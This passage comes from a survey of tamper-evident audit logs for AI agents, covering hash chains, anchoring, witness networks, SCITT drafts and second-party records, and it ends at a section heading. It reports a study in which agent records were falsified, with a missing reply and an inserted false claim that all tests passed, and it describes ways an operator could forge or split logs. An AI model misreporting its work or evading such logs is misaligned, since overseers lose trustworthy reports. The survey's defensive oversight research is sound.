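{"amount":450,"tool":"create_refund"}
```

But they are different strings of bytes, so their hashes differ. If a database returned the fields in a new order, a log that no one had tampered with would look altered.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one standard way to write any piece of JSON. A program removes the spaces between elements, writes numbers in a fixed format (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002), sorts the field names and encodes the result in UTF-8. These steps turn both lines above into the second one.

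The scheme can confuse very large numbers because it stores each number in a common computer format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. It treats 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as the same number, so someone could swap one account number for the other without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Agent Flight Recorder avoids JSON's problems with numbers and field order by using a binary format, CBOR, in its strict deterministic form.

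### Personal data in a log that nobody can edit

A log that exposes every edit seems to conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. If an entry contains the customer's complaint, deleting the complaint breaks the hash chain.

The usual solution is to keep the complaint elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. In a dispute, the shop can produce the complaint, and the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. If the customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the complaint, and the chain still verifies because the logged hash hasn't changed. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, does this for sensitive arguments in tool calls. Kodathala's gateway encrypts sensitive content and clears it on request, but keeps the row in the log.

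Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys. But the program derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and anyone who obtained that key, for example by subpoena, could read the whole batch. Schneier and Kelsey had already used a separate key for each entry in 1998, so that a reader could open some entries without being able to change any.

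A hash doesn't hide data that people can guess. If a log contains the hash of a refund amount, and the shop never refunds more than 1,000 dollars, there are only 100,000 possible amounts in dollars and cents. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the one that matches. Staff names are even easier to guess. Deleting the original data doesn't help, because anyone can still test guesses against the hash.

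The standard remedy is a salt, a long random value that the program hashes together with the data. The shop stores the salt with the data and gives it to anyone entitled to check. Once the shop erases both, nobody can test a guess against the hash. Schneier and Kelsey's chain offers similar protection because it hashes the encrypted entries, so nobody can test a guess without the key. Agent Flight Recorder's chain contains a hash of the readable content, so someone might still be able to guess content that is short or predictable.

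### The Agent Audit Trail format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs that combines several of these parts. Sharif submitted the first version to the IETF in March as an individual draft, which does not imply IETF approval. The second version, dated 19 August, still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, although the postponement was already in force. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on the AI life cycle.

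Each record has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. The chain rule is:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, computed over the RFC 8785 form and written in hexadecimal. The format has no Merkle tree, so proving that a record belongs to a session requires going through the chain.

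Under this rule, no hash covers the newest record, because only the next record would contain one. If the refund is the latest entry, someone can change it without breaking any link. The format allows a signature, but in the basic arrangement the signing key belongs to the agent, so whoever runs the harness could probably change the record and sign it again.

A session should end with a closing record that gives the number of records and a hash covering the whole session. An agent that crashes doesn't write one, so Sharif recommends that monitoring software add a closing record marked as crash recovery. If someone deletes the last seven records and the closing record, the session will therefore look like one that crashed, and the monitoring software might add a new closing record to what remains.

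To protect privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. A record of the refund would contain the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, but not the arguments themselves, such as the amount. An auditor would have to get the original arguments from a separate system or guess them.

One of these hashes is a fingerprint of an action's full content. The format doesn't require a salt, so short inputs are easy to identify by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results. Sharif writes that the hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true of SHA-256 in general but doesn't rule out guessing. In the draft's own example, the hash of the agent's input begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the hash of the word "test". That input is presumably a placeholder, but a customer's surname would be almost as easy to find.

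Erasure is the weakest part of the design. To remove a record, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and place in the chain and gives a reason for the deletion. The tombstone's hash differs from the original record's, which breaks the next link, so Sharif stores the original hash in the tombstone and has checkers accept the break. But anyone with write access could turn an awkward record into a tombstone, cite data protection law and copy in the original hash. The original signature stays in the tombstone but no longer matches its content, and the rules do not require a new signature on the deletion. A reader could tell that a record had been removed, but not whether the stated reason was genuine. Keeping personal data outside the chain from the start avoids the problem.

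Another draft, AGTP-LOG, published by the IETF (2026), has the platform that runs the log sign the entries, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. Sharif similarly recommends that records for agents with higher trust levels come from a separate component with its own key. Sharif also recommends copying each session's hash to a separate append-only store, and having someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy of the log. An operator can ignore all of these recommendations and still follow the format.

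## The view that outsiders must hold the log's fingerprint: anchoring and witnessing

An administrator who controls the whole log and its signing key can edit an entry and rewrite everything after it. In the last section's toy chain, only the old final hash, 89, would have revealed the edit. People who hold the third view conclude that someone outside the shop has to keep that hash.

Halo-record is an open-source recorder that Brian Kuan wrote for AI agents. Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that an outside party only needs to store the number of records and the newest hash at intervals. For the shop, these would be 4 and 89, which are enough to reveal whether records had been rewritten or removed from the end of the log. If the shop controlled the party storing these numbers, the shop could rely on them but its customers could not, because the shop could change both copies.

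Placing a checkpoint where the operator cannot change it is known as anchoring. Cryptographers first did it with newspapers.

### Newspapers and linked timestamps

In *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta proposed that a service for dating digital files link the hashes of all its customers' documents into one chain. A service that only adds a date and signs the result could backdate a file. With the chain, it would also have to recompute every later hash, but customers would already hold certificates based on the old ones. Security then depends on the hash function and on "the reliable availability of certain hash values" (Haber and Stornetta, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*).

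Customers lose their certificates, though, and few people care about a stranger's paperwork. To handle many such routine transactions, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested combining the hashes in a tree and printing only the top one in a newspaper. Each customer keeps a short Merkle proof that links their document to the printed hash. Libraries in many places hold copies of the newspaper, so nobody can replace them all.

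A mailing-list post, *Digital Timestamping* (1994), mentions printing the hash in a Sunday New York Times advertisement, which it calls a "widely witnessed event". The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), which shows Haber in 2018 with that day's newspaper and the hash circled in red.

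A printed hash sets only the latest date an entry could have been written, but that can still expose backdating. If the shop anchors its log every night, an approval that Ortiz writes on Friday and dates Wednesday will be missing from Wednesday's and Thursday's checkpoints. Bayer and colleagues point out that proving an entry is no older than its stated date requires the entry to contain something nobody could have predicted. For example, an entry that includes Thursday's printed hash cannot have been written on Wednesday.

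### Timestamp services and EU law

Waiting for the Sunday newspaper leaves up to a week of entries unprotected. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines a faster method. The operator sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the log's contents. But anyone who controls its signing key could issue a token with a false date, and the standard does not require the linking that would expose this. An operator can reduce the risk by using several authorities.

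EU law gives extra weight to timestamps from "qualified" providers, which national authorities supervise. Under the eIDAS regulation, a court presumes that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that the stamped data has not changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise. This presumption would help the shop if a customer accused it of editing the refund entry after the stamp, but it would not help show that Ortiz had approved the refund.

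Giovanni Racioppi plans to use that presumption in his system, *Mandato*. A manager signs a "mandate", which might let the shop's agent refund up to 200 dollars on its own and larger amounts after a human confirms. The mandate can also cap the total for a period. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate and refuses any call the mandate doesn't cover. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot bypass it. The proxy logs each decision in a hash chain, along with the version of the mandate and the result of every test it applied.

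At intervals the system seals a Merkle root of recent decisions with an RFC 3161 timestamp. Racioppi wants to move to qualified timestamps later, and eventually to issue extracts of the log as sealed evidence for court. An operator could still suppress a decision before the next seal, which Racioppi calls "an honest limitation". To address this, Racioppi suggests shorter intervals or a second party's signature. The system is still under construction, and there are no measurements yet. The planned measurements include how long an outsider would need to verify a million records.

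### Public ledgers

Bitcoin and similar ledgers remove the need to choose an authority. Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, in which blocks of transactions form a hash chain. To change an old block, an attacker would have to redo the computing work behind it and every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd announced in 2016, makes this free for users. The user's program mixes the hash with a random value and sends the result to "calendar" servers. The servers combine hashes from many users in a Merkle tree and put the root in a single Bitcoin transaction, and their operators pay the fee. A dishonest server could fail to stamp a hash, but it couldn't forge a stamp. The user has to come back later for the finished proof. The date is approximate because Bitcoin accepts blocks dated up to two hours in the future.

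*Agent Flight Recorder* anchors to ledgers of the Ethereum family, which charge for computation in units called gas. It groups events into batches of, say, 100, and posts one 32-byte root for each batch. Each root also covers the previous batch's root, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Its designers measured about 91,800 gas per anchor over 100 transactions on a test network. They assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, and 2,500 dollars per ether:

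91,800 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 2,500 = 0.0023 dollars per anchor

Anchoring a log of 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors and costs about $2.30. The same anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, assuming a gas price of 30 gwei. Smaller batches leave fewer events exposed but cost more. On the cheaper network, anchoring the whole log would cost $22.95 in batches of 10 and 23 cents in batches of 1,000.

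The table below compares the options for an agent that logs one event a second. Apart from Agent Flight Recorder's, the gaps are illustrative.

| Anchor | Whom a verifier must trust | Cost to the operator | Gap between anchors | Entries exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday newspaper | Libraries and archives | A share of an advertisement | 7 days | 604,800 |
| RFC 3161 service | The timestamp authority | Low | 1 hour | 3,600 |
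| EU qualified timestamp | A supervised authority | Usually a fee | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| OpenTimestamps | Most of Bitcoin's computing power | Free | 3 hours | 10,800 |
| Agent Flight Recorder, cheaper network | The ledger's continued operation | $2.30 per 100,000 events | 100 seconds | 100 |

The last row looks very good only if the agent is busy. Agent Flight Recorder closes a batch after a set number of events, so a shop that logged 200 events a day would wait half a day for each anchor. Hourly anchoring would suit that shop better and, at the same assumed prices, would cost about 20 dollars a year. The operator could also delay an anchor on purpose, so an outsider has to watch for late ones.

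Agent Flight Recorder does not recommend a public ledger for everyone. The ledger's main advantage is that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whose records to trust. The paper considers a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and says a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for a company with an agreed auditor. It does not test these alternatives against its own system. It also notes that a ledger holds only the root. If the shop loses the entries and has no copy elsewhere, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

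*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and calls to outside tools, immediately and individually, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches. The shop might anchor Ortiz's approval at once and its order lookups in an overnight batch. Brömme wrote the proposal in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and the design is untested.

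Brömme also warns against reading the order of events from the ledger. When several agents submit anchors at once, their order can depend on fees and network delays, so an approval might appear after the refund it authorised. Brömme therefore proposes using a separate program to number the events and link them before they go to the ledger.

### Two logs with valid anchors

Anchoring makes it hard to change a log afterward, but it does less to stop an operator from preparing two logs in advance. In the last section's toy Merkle tree, the shop's eight refunds had the root 52, and a version with 45 dollars in place of 450 had the root 93. The shop could send both roots to a timestamp authority on the same afternoon. The authority keeps no history of the shop's log, so it has no reason to object. Months later the shop could show its auditor the first log and the customer's lawyer the second,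 each with a genuine timestamp.

Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft submitted to the IETF, explains that checking one version more carefully won't reveal the split, because the shop can extend each version honestly from its own starting point and each will pass every consistency check. To notice the split, someone has to remember what the shop presented earlier.

Readers can check an anchor on a public ledger only if they know where to find it. OpenTimestamps puts only the combined root of many users' hashes in Bitcoin, so nobody would recognise the shop's second log there. Agent Flight Recorder addresses this by tying anchors to a named account and treating the earliest one for each batch as authentic. Its designers tested this rule by creating a second branch at ten different points in a log and comparing each with the anchored roots. The comparison exposed the false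 branch all ten times, while without anchors both branches looked valid.

That test assumes the reader knows which account is the right one. Agent Flight Recorder leaves it to operators to announce the account separately, for example in a signed document. A dishonest operator could give the auditor one account and the lawyer another.

### From Certificate Transparency to witnesses

The web has dealt with a similar problem since 2011, when attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, and issued false ones. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, and Google launched the first log in 2013.

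A certificate authority now submits each new certificate to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, normally 24 hours, and the authority attaches this promise to the certificate. Website owners, or services that work for them, check the logs for certificates that nobody requested. Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates give authorities a reason to take part.

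The browser typically relies on the log's promise without checking that the certificate is in the tree. A dishonest log could therefore make the promise and then show monitors a version without the certificate. To catch this, browsers and monitors would have to compare the roots they received. In 2016 the designers of a system called CoSi argued that this kind of checking can fail when it matters. An attacker who controls a victim's network can block the connection to honest servers, and asking a log about a certificate can reveal which site the person is visiting.

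CoSi moved the check earlier by having a group of independent witnesses sign each statement before anyone relies on it. The signatures are sent with the statement, so the reader needs no connection to the log. Newer logs have adopted a simpler version, which Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* demonstrates on a service for looking up people's encryption keys. Adding witnesses took 43 lines of code and delayed each new checkpoint by less than a second.

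### What a witness checks

Software developers have written shared specifications for witnesses. Under *tlog witness*, a log sends the witness its new checkpoint and a consistency proof from an earlier one. Suppose the witness last signed the shop's log when it had four entries and the root 88. The shop now submits a checkpoint for eight entries with the root 52. The witness does the following:

1. It checks the shop's signature on the new checkpoint.
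2. It checks that the proof starts from four entries, the size it last signed.
3. It uses the proof to confirm that the tree with root 52 begins with the same four entries as the tree with root 88.
4. It stores the new checkpoint, then signs it and adds the time.

If the shop submitted 93 instead, the proof would fail and the witness would refuse to sign. Mih wants the witness to treat that refusal as evidence that someone has altered the log, not as an error to retry.

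A witness never sees the refunds. The companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, defines the signature as a statement that, at the given time, this root belonged to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. The timestamp also helps readers detect a log operator who hides recent entries by serving an old checkpoint. A reader who expects a new signature every day will notice one from last month.

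Witnessing takes so little work that Valsorda thinks witnesses can run free of charge as public infrastructure. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. Mih would prefer it to store every checkpoint, because an old one can expose history that someone forged with a stolen key.

A witness can compare versions of one named log, but it can't tell whether the shop keeps another log under a different name. Mih acknowledges this and leaves other arrangements to tie the log to an accountable organisation. For example, the shop's contract with its customers could name the log, so that no other log would count in a dispute.

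### How many witnesses are enough

A single witness could help the shop cheat by signing both 52 and 93. Readers therefore usually require signatures from several witnesses. Suppose they require k signatures from a group of n. To support two incompatible logs, the shop needs k signatures on each, or 2k in all. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, so the shop needs at least 2k − n dishonest ones. For a group of ten:

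| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring five of the ten witnesses does not prevent a split view, because the shop can show one log to five honest witnesses and another log to the other five. Requiring all ten gives the best protection, but a single outage stops the log from publishing a checkpoint. Seven seems a reasonable compromise, since a split view would need four dishonest witnesses and the log still works with three offline.

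Ordinary users and monitors can require different numbers of witness signatures. In Valsorda's example, users accept three signatures out of ten, so monitors must receive at least eight. If the log showed the two groups different versions, at least one witness would have had to sign both, because three and eight add up to more than ten. The low threshold lets users keep working through many witness outages, but a single dishonest witness that signs both versions is enough to deceive them.

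Valsorda's keyserver requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. By the formula, one dishonest witness is enough to split the log. Geomys is Valsorda's own organisation and also runs the keyserver, so it could show one log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, and sign both itself. This may not matter much in a demonstration, but it would matter a lot for an agent's log. Mih's draft rules it out by counting a witness run by the log's operator only as a copy. If readers required both outside signatures instead, splitting the log would take two dishonest witnesses, but either one could halt the log by going offline.

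### The witnesses running in 2026

An earlier network, ArmoredWitness, had many devices but only one organisation behind them, Google's TrustFabric team. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* called for more independent operators. Witnesses should be counted by independent operator, because ten machines under one manager are effectively one witness.

Several organisations now run witnesses, and the Witness Network keeps public lists of logs that these witnesses add automatically. The services are still young. The TrustFabric team runs development and staging witnesses and is preparing a production one, according to Transparency.dev. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs, and no one is paged when that witness goes down. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing and a staging witness, both run on a best-effort basis with support promised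 until December 2029. IPng's production witness has no launch date.

The witnesses seem to have enough capacity. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. If it could sustain both at once, each log could submit a checkpoint about every 83 seconds. At the normal limit of 100 requests a second, the interval would be more than eight minutes. Valsorda registered the keyserver for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. A log on that schedule that records one event a second would have about 60 entries exposed, and the witnessing would be free. The shop could experiment with these witnesses today, but promising customers a guarantee that depends on them would be unwise.

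### Outside custody of agent records

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is designing a general system for this kind of outside record. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its published rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone can later check the receipt without asking the issuer. The receipt format is a published standard, RFC 9942, but the overall architecture was still a draft in August 2026.

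Two drafts by individuals apply SCITT to agents in different ways. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have the operator register every important action with an independent custodian that has no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. A refund would qualify because it transfers money. The custodian admits a record only if it has the next number in the sequence, contains the previous record's hash and arrives within 300 seconds of capture. The operator gets a receipt for each refund, and a skipped number is immediately visible.

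The 300-second rule limits the delay between capturing an action and submitting the record, but not the delay between the action and its capture. Ortiz's approval could be dated Wednesday, captured on Friday and submitted a minute later, and still meet the rule. But the record would show both dates, so an auditor could ask about them.

In Mih's design, the operator keeps the entries and sends out only checkpoints. The stated reason is that registering every record would be impractical for an operator producing thousands a day. The operator must declare the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so a late one is a warning sign. The operator can backdate an entry by at most that interval plus the time the witness takes. With a five-minute interval and a one-second delay, that is 301 seconds. The drawback is that the witness cannot look up a particular refund, so the shop has to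 produce the entry and its proof.

Buyers of such a service would need to check what its receipts prove. An ordinary SCITT service can accept Mih's checkpoints without comparing them with earlier ones. Its receipt then proves only that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, so the shop could obtain receipts for both 52 and 93. Mih also says a witnessed log proves completeness, meaning that nobody has removed an entry from a range the log has committed to. A refund that the harness never logged would leave no gap in that range.

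Neither draft has IETF approval. Emirdag's, dated April, was due to expire on 15 October 2026 unless someone renewed it.

### What the checkpoints reveal

Outsiders can learn something from a log's fingerprints even without seeing the entries. If the number of entries rises by 40 overnight and by 400 after a product launch, a competitor can guess that the launch went badly. Mih says that a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and schedule, and suggests adding dummy entries if the size is sensitive. The shop could fill every hourly batch up to 100 entries. Emirdag's custodian would learn more, because each record shows the agent's identity, the position in the sequence and the time to the millisecond. Emirdag therefore asks custodians to protect this information as carefully as the content.

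Privacy partly conflicts with protection against split views. OpenTimestamps reveals very little because it mixes many users' hashes, but this also lets an operator anchor a second log without anyone noticing. Agent Flight Recorder's named account makes a second branch visible, but it also makes public each time the agent completes another batch. Witnesses are a compromise if they keep the checkpoints confidential, although the free public ones are built for open logs. For most organizations, dummy entries are probably enough, and they cost little to store.

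### Who would serve as a witness, and for whom

Most public witnesses depend on goodwill. IPng Networks, for example, describes its witness as a courtesy to other developers. Goodwill has worked so far for software and website certificates, where many of the volunteers benefit from a safer web. It's less clear why they would watch the private log of a shop's refund agent.

Kuan hopes to charge for a hosted witness and told Zorz that vendors sign up "because it closes deals". A customer's security team can check the log without relying on the vendor's word. Kuan admits that most adopters so far are engineers and researchers trying it out. Agent Flight Recorder suggests another incentive, in which operators deposit money and anyone who proves fraud can claim it.

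A witness that depends on the operator's fees may be reluctant to accuse the operator. A system with a single custodian has no defence against this. Emirdag concedes that a custodian and an operator who collude can fabricate or suppress records undetected, and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Several witnesses make collusion harder, particularly if customers or insurers choose some of them.

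In their early work, Haber and Stornetta proposed a more radical solution: using the document's own hash to pick witnesses at random from a large pool. The number of witnesses matters here too. If a tenth of the pool is corrupt and the hash picks five witnesses, all five will be corrupt about once in 100,000 tries. A cheat with a laptop could try that many versions of the document almost instantly by making harmless changes, such as adding spaces. With twenty witnesses, it would take about 10²⁰ tries, far more than a laptop could make.

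Even with honest witnesses, a log needs monitors to check its entries. Möller, a developer of the Sigsum transparency log, thinks a witness's signature is mainly valuable for showing that an item is public and hard to "un-publish", so that monitors can find misuse. Valsorda likewise considers a transparency log useless without monitoring. Monitoring works well for certificates, because a website's owner can read the public log and recognise a false one, but the shop's entries are private and no outsider reads them. The shop's auditor would have to act as the monitor, and customers could help by asking for proof that their own refunds are in the log.

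### Sealed but false entries

The most serious objection is that neither anchoring nor witnessing shows whether an entry is true. A log can be, in Mih's words, "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". Brömme writes that, with agents, a compromised recorder could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The chain that Dai and colleagues added to aider's false records would have been as easy to anchor as a chain of true ones.

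Supporters of anchoring accept this. Their best reply is that anchoring gives the shop less time to make up a false entry. Without an anchor, the shop can wait until the customer complains, find out what evidence exists, and then write an entry to match. With an anchor every few minutes, it has to invent Ortiz's approval before it knows that anyone will ask. With witnesses as well, it has to show the auditor and the customer's lawyer the same log. Together, these make it much harder to lie after the fact, which is probably when most cover-ups start.

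Witnessing does little against a harness that writes false entries from the start, whether because of a bug or because an agent has tampered with its input. If the harness falsely records Ortiz's approval as the refund goes out, the witnesses will countersign the log a moment later. Only a record that the harness did not write, such as Ortiz's own list of approvals, could contradict the false entry.

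## The view that a second party must write its own record

Neither a hash chain nor a witness can show whether an entry is true. People who hold the fourth view therefore want a second record, written by someone the harness doesn't control, for auditors to compare with the first. Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" if only its writer backs it.

Nian and colleagues, by contrast, grade a log's integrity only by how it is protected from tampering, from 0 for no protection, through 1 for append-only storage and 2 for a hash chain, to 3 for digital signatures. The false records that aider wrote in Dai and colleagues' test had a valid hash chain, so they would score 2, and a signature from the harness would raise them to 3. Nian and colleagues separately measure how many of an agent's relevant actions appear in its log, but that measure also needs a count of those actions from an outside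 source.

### Computers that keep records of each other

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way for computers run by different organisations to hold each other to account. Suppose the shop and its payment company both used it. When the shop's computer sends the refund request, it logs the message and attaches a signed hash of its log up to that entry. The payment company's computer logs the arrival and replies with a signed hash of its own log. Each side has proof that the other recorded the message. If the shop later produces a log without the request, the payment company can show a signed hash that doesn't match it. The shop can't invent an incoming message either, because the entry would need the sender's signature.

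A few other computers act as witnesses. Unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, they read the entries. They collect the signed hashes, check that all of them fit a single log, and replay the logged inputs through a clean copy of the software. If the clean copy produces different outputs from those in the log, the computer under review has not followed its program.

PeerReview can't check facts that enter from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Nobody could detect the error without another station nearby or a satellite image. A false approval from Ortiz would be the same kind of fault if Ortiz's own device kept no log. Two computers that break the protocol can also hide the messages they send each other, as long as the effects don't reach a computer that follows it. The full guarantee suits systems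 of a few hundred computers, because message traffic grows with the square of their number. Users who accept a small chance of missing a fault can run PeerReview on far more computers.

PeerReview also has to be built into each program. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by recording a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A customer who relies on the machine saves the signed hashes that arrive with its messages. Later the customer asks for the log and replays the recorded inputs on a trusted copy of the machine.

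Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats for the game Counter-Strike and found that this method would detect all of them. Cheaters could in principle rewrite 22 of the cheats to avoid detection, though with difficulty. The method would detect the other four in any form. One example is unlimited ammunition, since a player in an honest game can't fire more shots than they have. The system lowered the game's frame rate by 14% and produced about 148 megabytes of compressed log an hour.

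An auditor could replay an agent's harness in the same way if the log contained the model's replies as inputs, but would still need to know that those replies were genuine. In the virtual machine design, the machine can't forge incoming messages because their senders sign them. A model provider could sign its replies for the same purpose.

### Asking the bank

Auditors of company accounts also use a second party's records. To find out how much cash a company has, an auditor can ask its bank, a request known as a confirmation. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for confirmations in audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

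Much of the standard aims to keep the company out of the exchange. The auditor has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies directly, and should consider whether the outside party has a reason to mislead. An intermediary may carry the messages, unless the company can override its controls. A 2023 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, mentions that inspections continued to find problems with auditors' confirmations, and that there were enforcement cases over failures such as not keeping control of the process.

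A request that leaves the amount blank may give better evidence than one that states the amount and asks the recipient to agree, though fewer recipients may reply. The shop's auditor would therefore learn more by asking the payment company for a list of November's refunds than by asking it to confirm the 39 in the shop's log, because the list would also include the fortieth. Requests that need an answer only if the recipient disagrees give much weaker evidence, as when a shop emails each customer the amount of their refund and hears no complaints.

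### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They had a language model read each framework's source code and quote the file and line behind each verdict. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing suitable for an outside audit. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. One of these added a checksum, which the framework also computed.

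Another company's model produced the same verdict for 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other partial credit. Human reviewers checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The study covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded products such as Claude Code.

SWE-agent's missing tool calls show that a single writer's record can be incomplete even when nobody interferes. The researchers ran the harness unmodified and discovered the gaps only because they had their own record of the model's traffic. Across 28 runs the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved files. Most of the missing calls had been sent several at a time, and others contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The model saw the rejections, so anyone reading the saved files later would have a less complete account than the model had during the run.

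Only 33 of 365 unaltered records had faults that would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A sceptic could fairly reply that developers should use a second writer in testing, fix the harness, and then remove the second writer. That would fix most bugs, but it wouldn't help against an operator who changes the harness afterwards.

### What readers can tell from one record

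Auditors might not need a second record if careful readers could spot a false one. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could, using five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks. Eight tasks use small programs to recreate faults from real incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software repairs. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt, producing 140 records.

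Three language models read the records. They had to name the fault the agent was dealing with, quote their evidence and say whether anyone had altered the record. They also received two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the code changes at the end. Human volunteers did some of the same work on smaller samples. The results, in percent, were:

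| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it believed corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered records noticed | Honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 87 | 69 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 96 | 41 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 94 | 48 | 49 | 20 |
| Human panel | 79 | – | – | 37 | 10 |

The record helped the models find the fault, since none scored above 17% with the final code alone. They were much worse at judging their own evidence, overrating it by 18 to 55 percentage points. The study uses a generous standard for corroboration, accepting any quotation that isn't from the agent's own words, even tool output that the harness saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, although the models had just two such items to quote.

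For the tampering test, the researchers removed, changed or added one message in each of 115 records. They kept improving the program that made these edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, identified the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so the edits were fairly careful. Claude and DeepSeek each detected about half of them. Gemini detected more but also flagged two in five unaltered records. Twenty volunteers, with three judging each copy, detected 37%.

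At these rates, Claude's flags would be hard to use in practice. Suppose an auditor gives Claude 1,000 records, of which 10 are altered. Claude would flag about 5 of the altered records and about 52 of the unaltered ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

The models had particular trouble detecting missing messages. Dai and colleagues showed Claude and DeepSeek honest records and ones that aider had falsified, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. In the other falsified records, aider had added the sentence "I re-ran the failing test and the whole suite; every test passes". Claude caught this every time when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the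 sentence as the agent's report all 14 times.

A stronger model would probably catch more of these edits, but even an excellent reader can't find an inconsistency if a false entry fits everything else in the record.

### Comparing the two records

A harness can write what it likes in its log, but to do any work it has to call the model and act on the surrounding computer. Dai and colleagues put their second writer at these two points. The method has six steps:

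1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
2. On the computer where the agent works, another program logs every process that starts, its result and every file that changes.
3. Both programs write to an append-only ledger outside the harness's control, with a hash chain and an outside timestamp on the newest entry.
4. After the run, a checking program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
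5. The program looks in the record for each unit of model traffic in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
6. The program looks in the ledger for each unit in the record. If one is missing there, the harness invented or changed it.

Suppose the shop's agent asks for approvals through a tool, so that any answer from Ortiz would pass through the model's traffic. The two accounts of the refund might look like this:

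```
ledger (second writer)           record (harness)

look up ticket 5518              look up ticket 5518
result: charge ch-204, 450.00    result: charge ch-204, 450.00
                                 approval: ap-77, manager Ortiz
create_refund ch-204, 450.00     create_refund ch-204, 45.00
result: refund issued            result: refund issued
```

The checking program looks for each ledger entry in the record and can't find a refund request for 450 dollars. It also looks for each record entry in the ledger and can't find the approval or a request for 45 dollars. Checking in only one direction would have missed the invented approval or shown only one of the two amounts.

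The example depends on how the harness handles approvals. If it prompts Ortiz directly and never passes the answer to the model, a genuine approval would be missing from the ledger too. The checking program therefore needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes. Each exemption could also let a false entry go undetected.

The researchers use a program to compare the records because giving the ledger to a reader helped little. In the main set of runs, also giving the three models the ledger changed their success at naming the fault by about two points or less. The study did not test whether the ledger would help the models notice alterations.

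### How well the comparison worked

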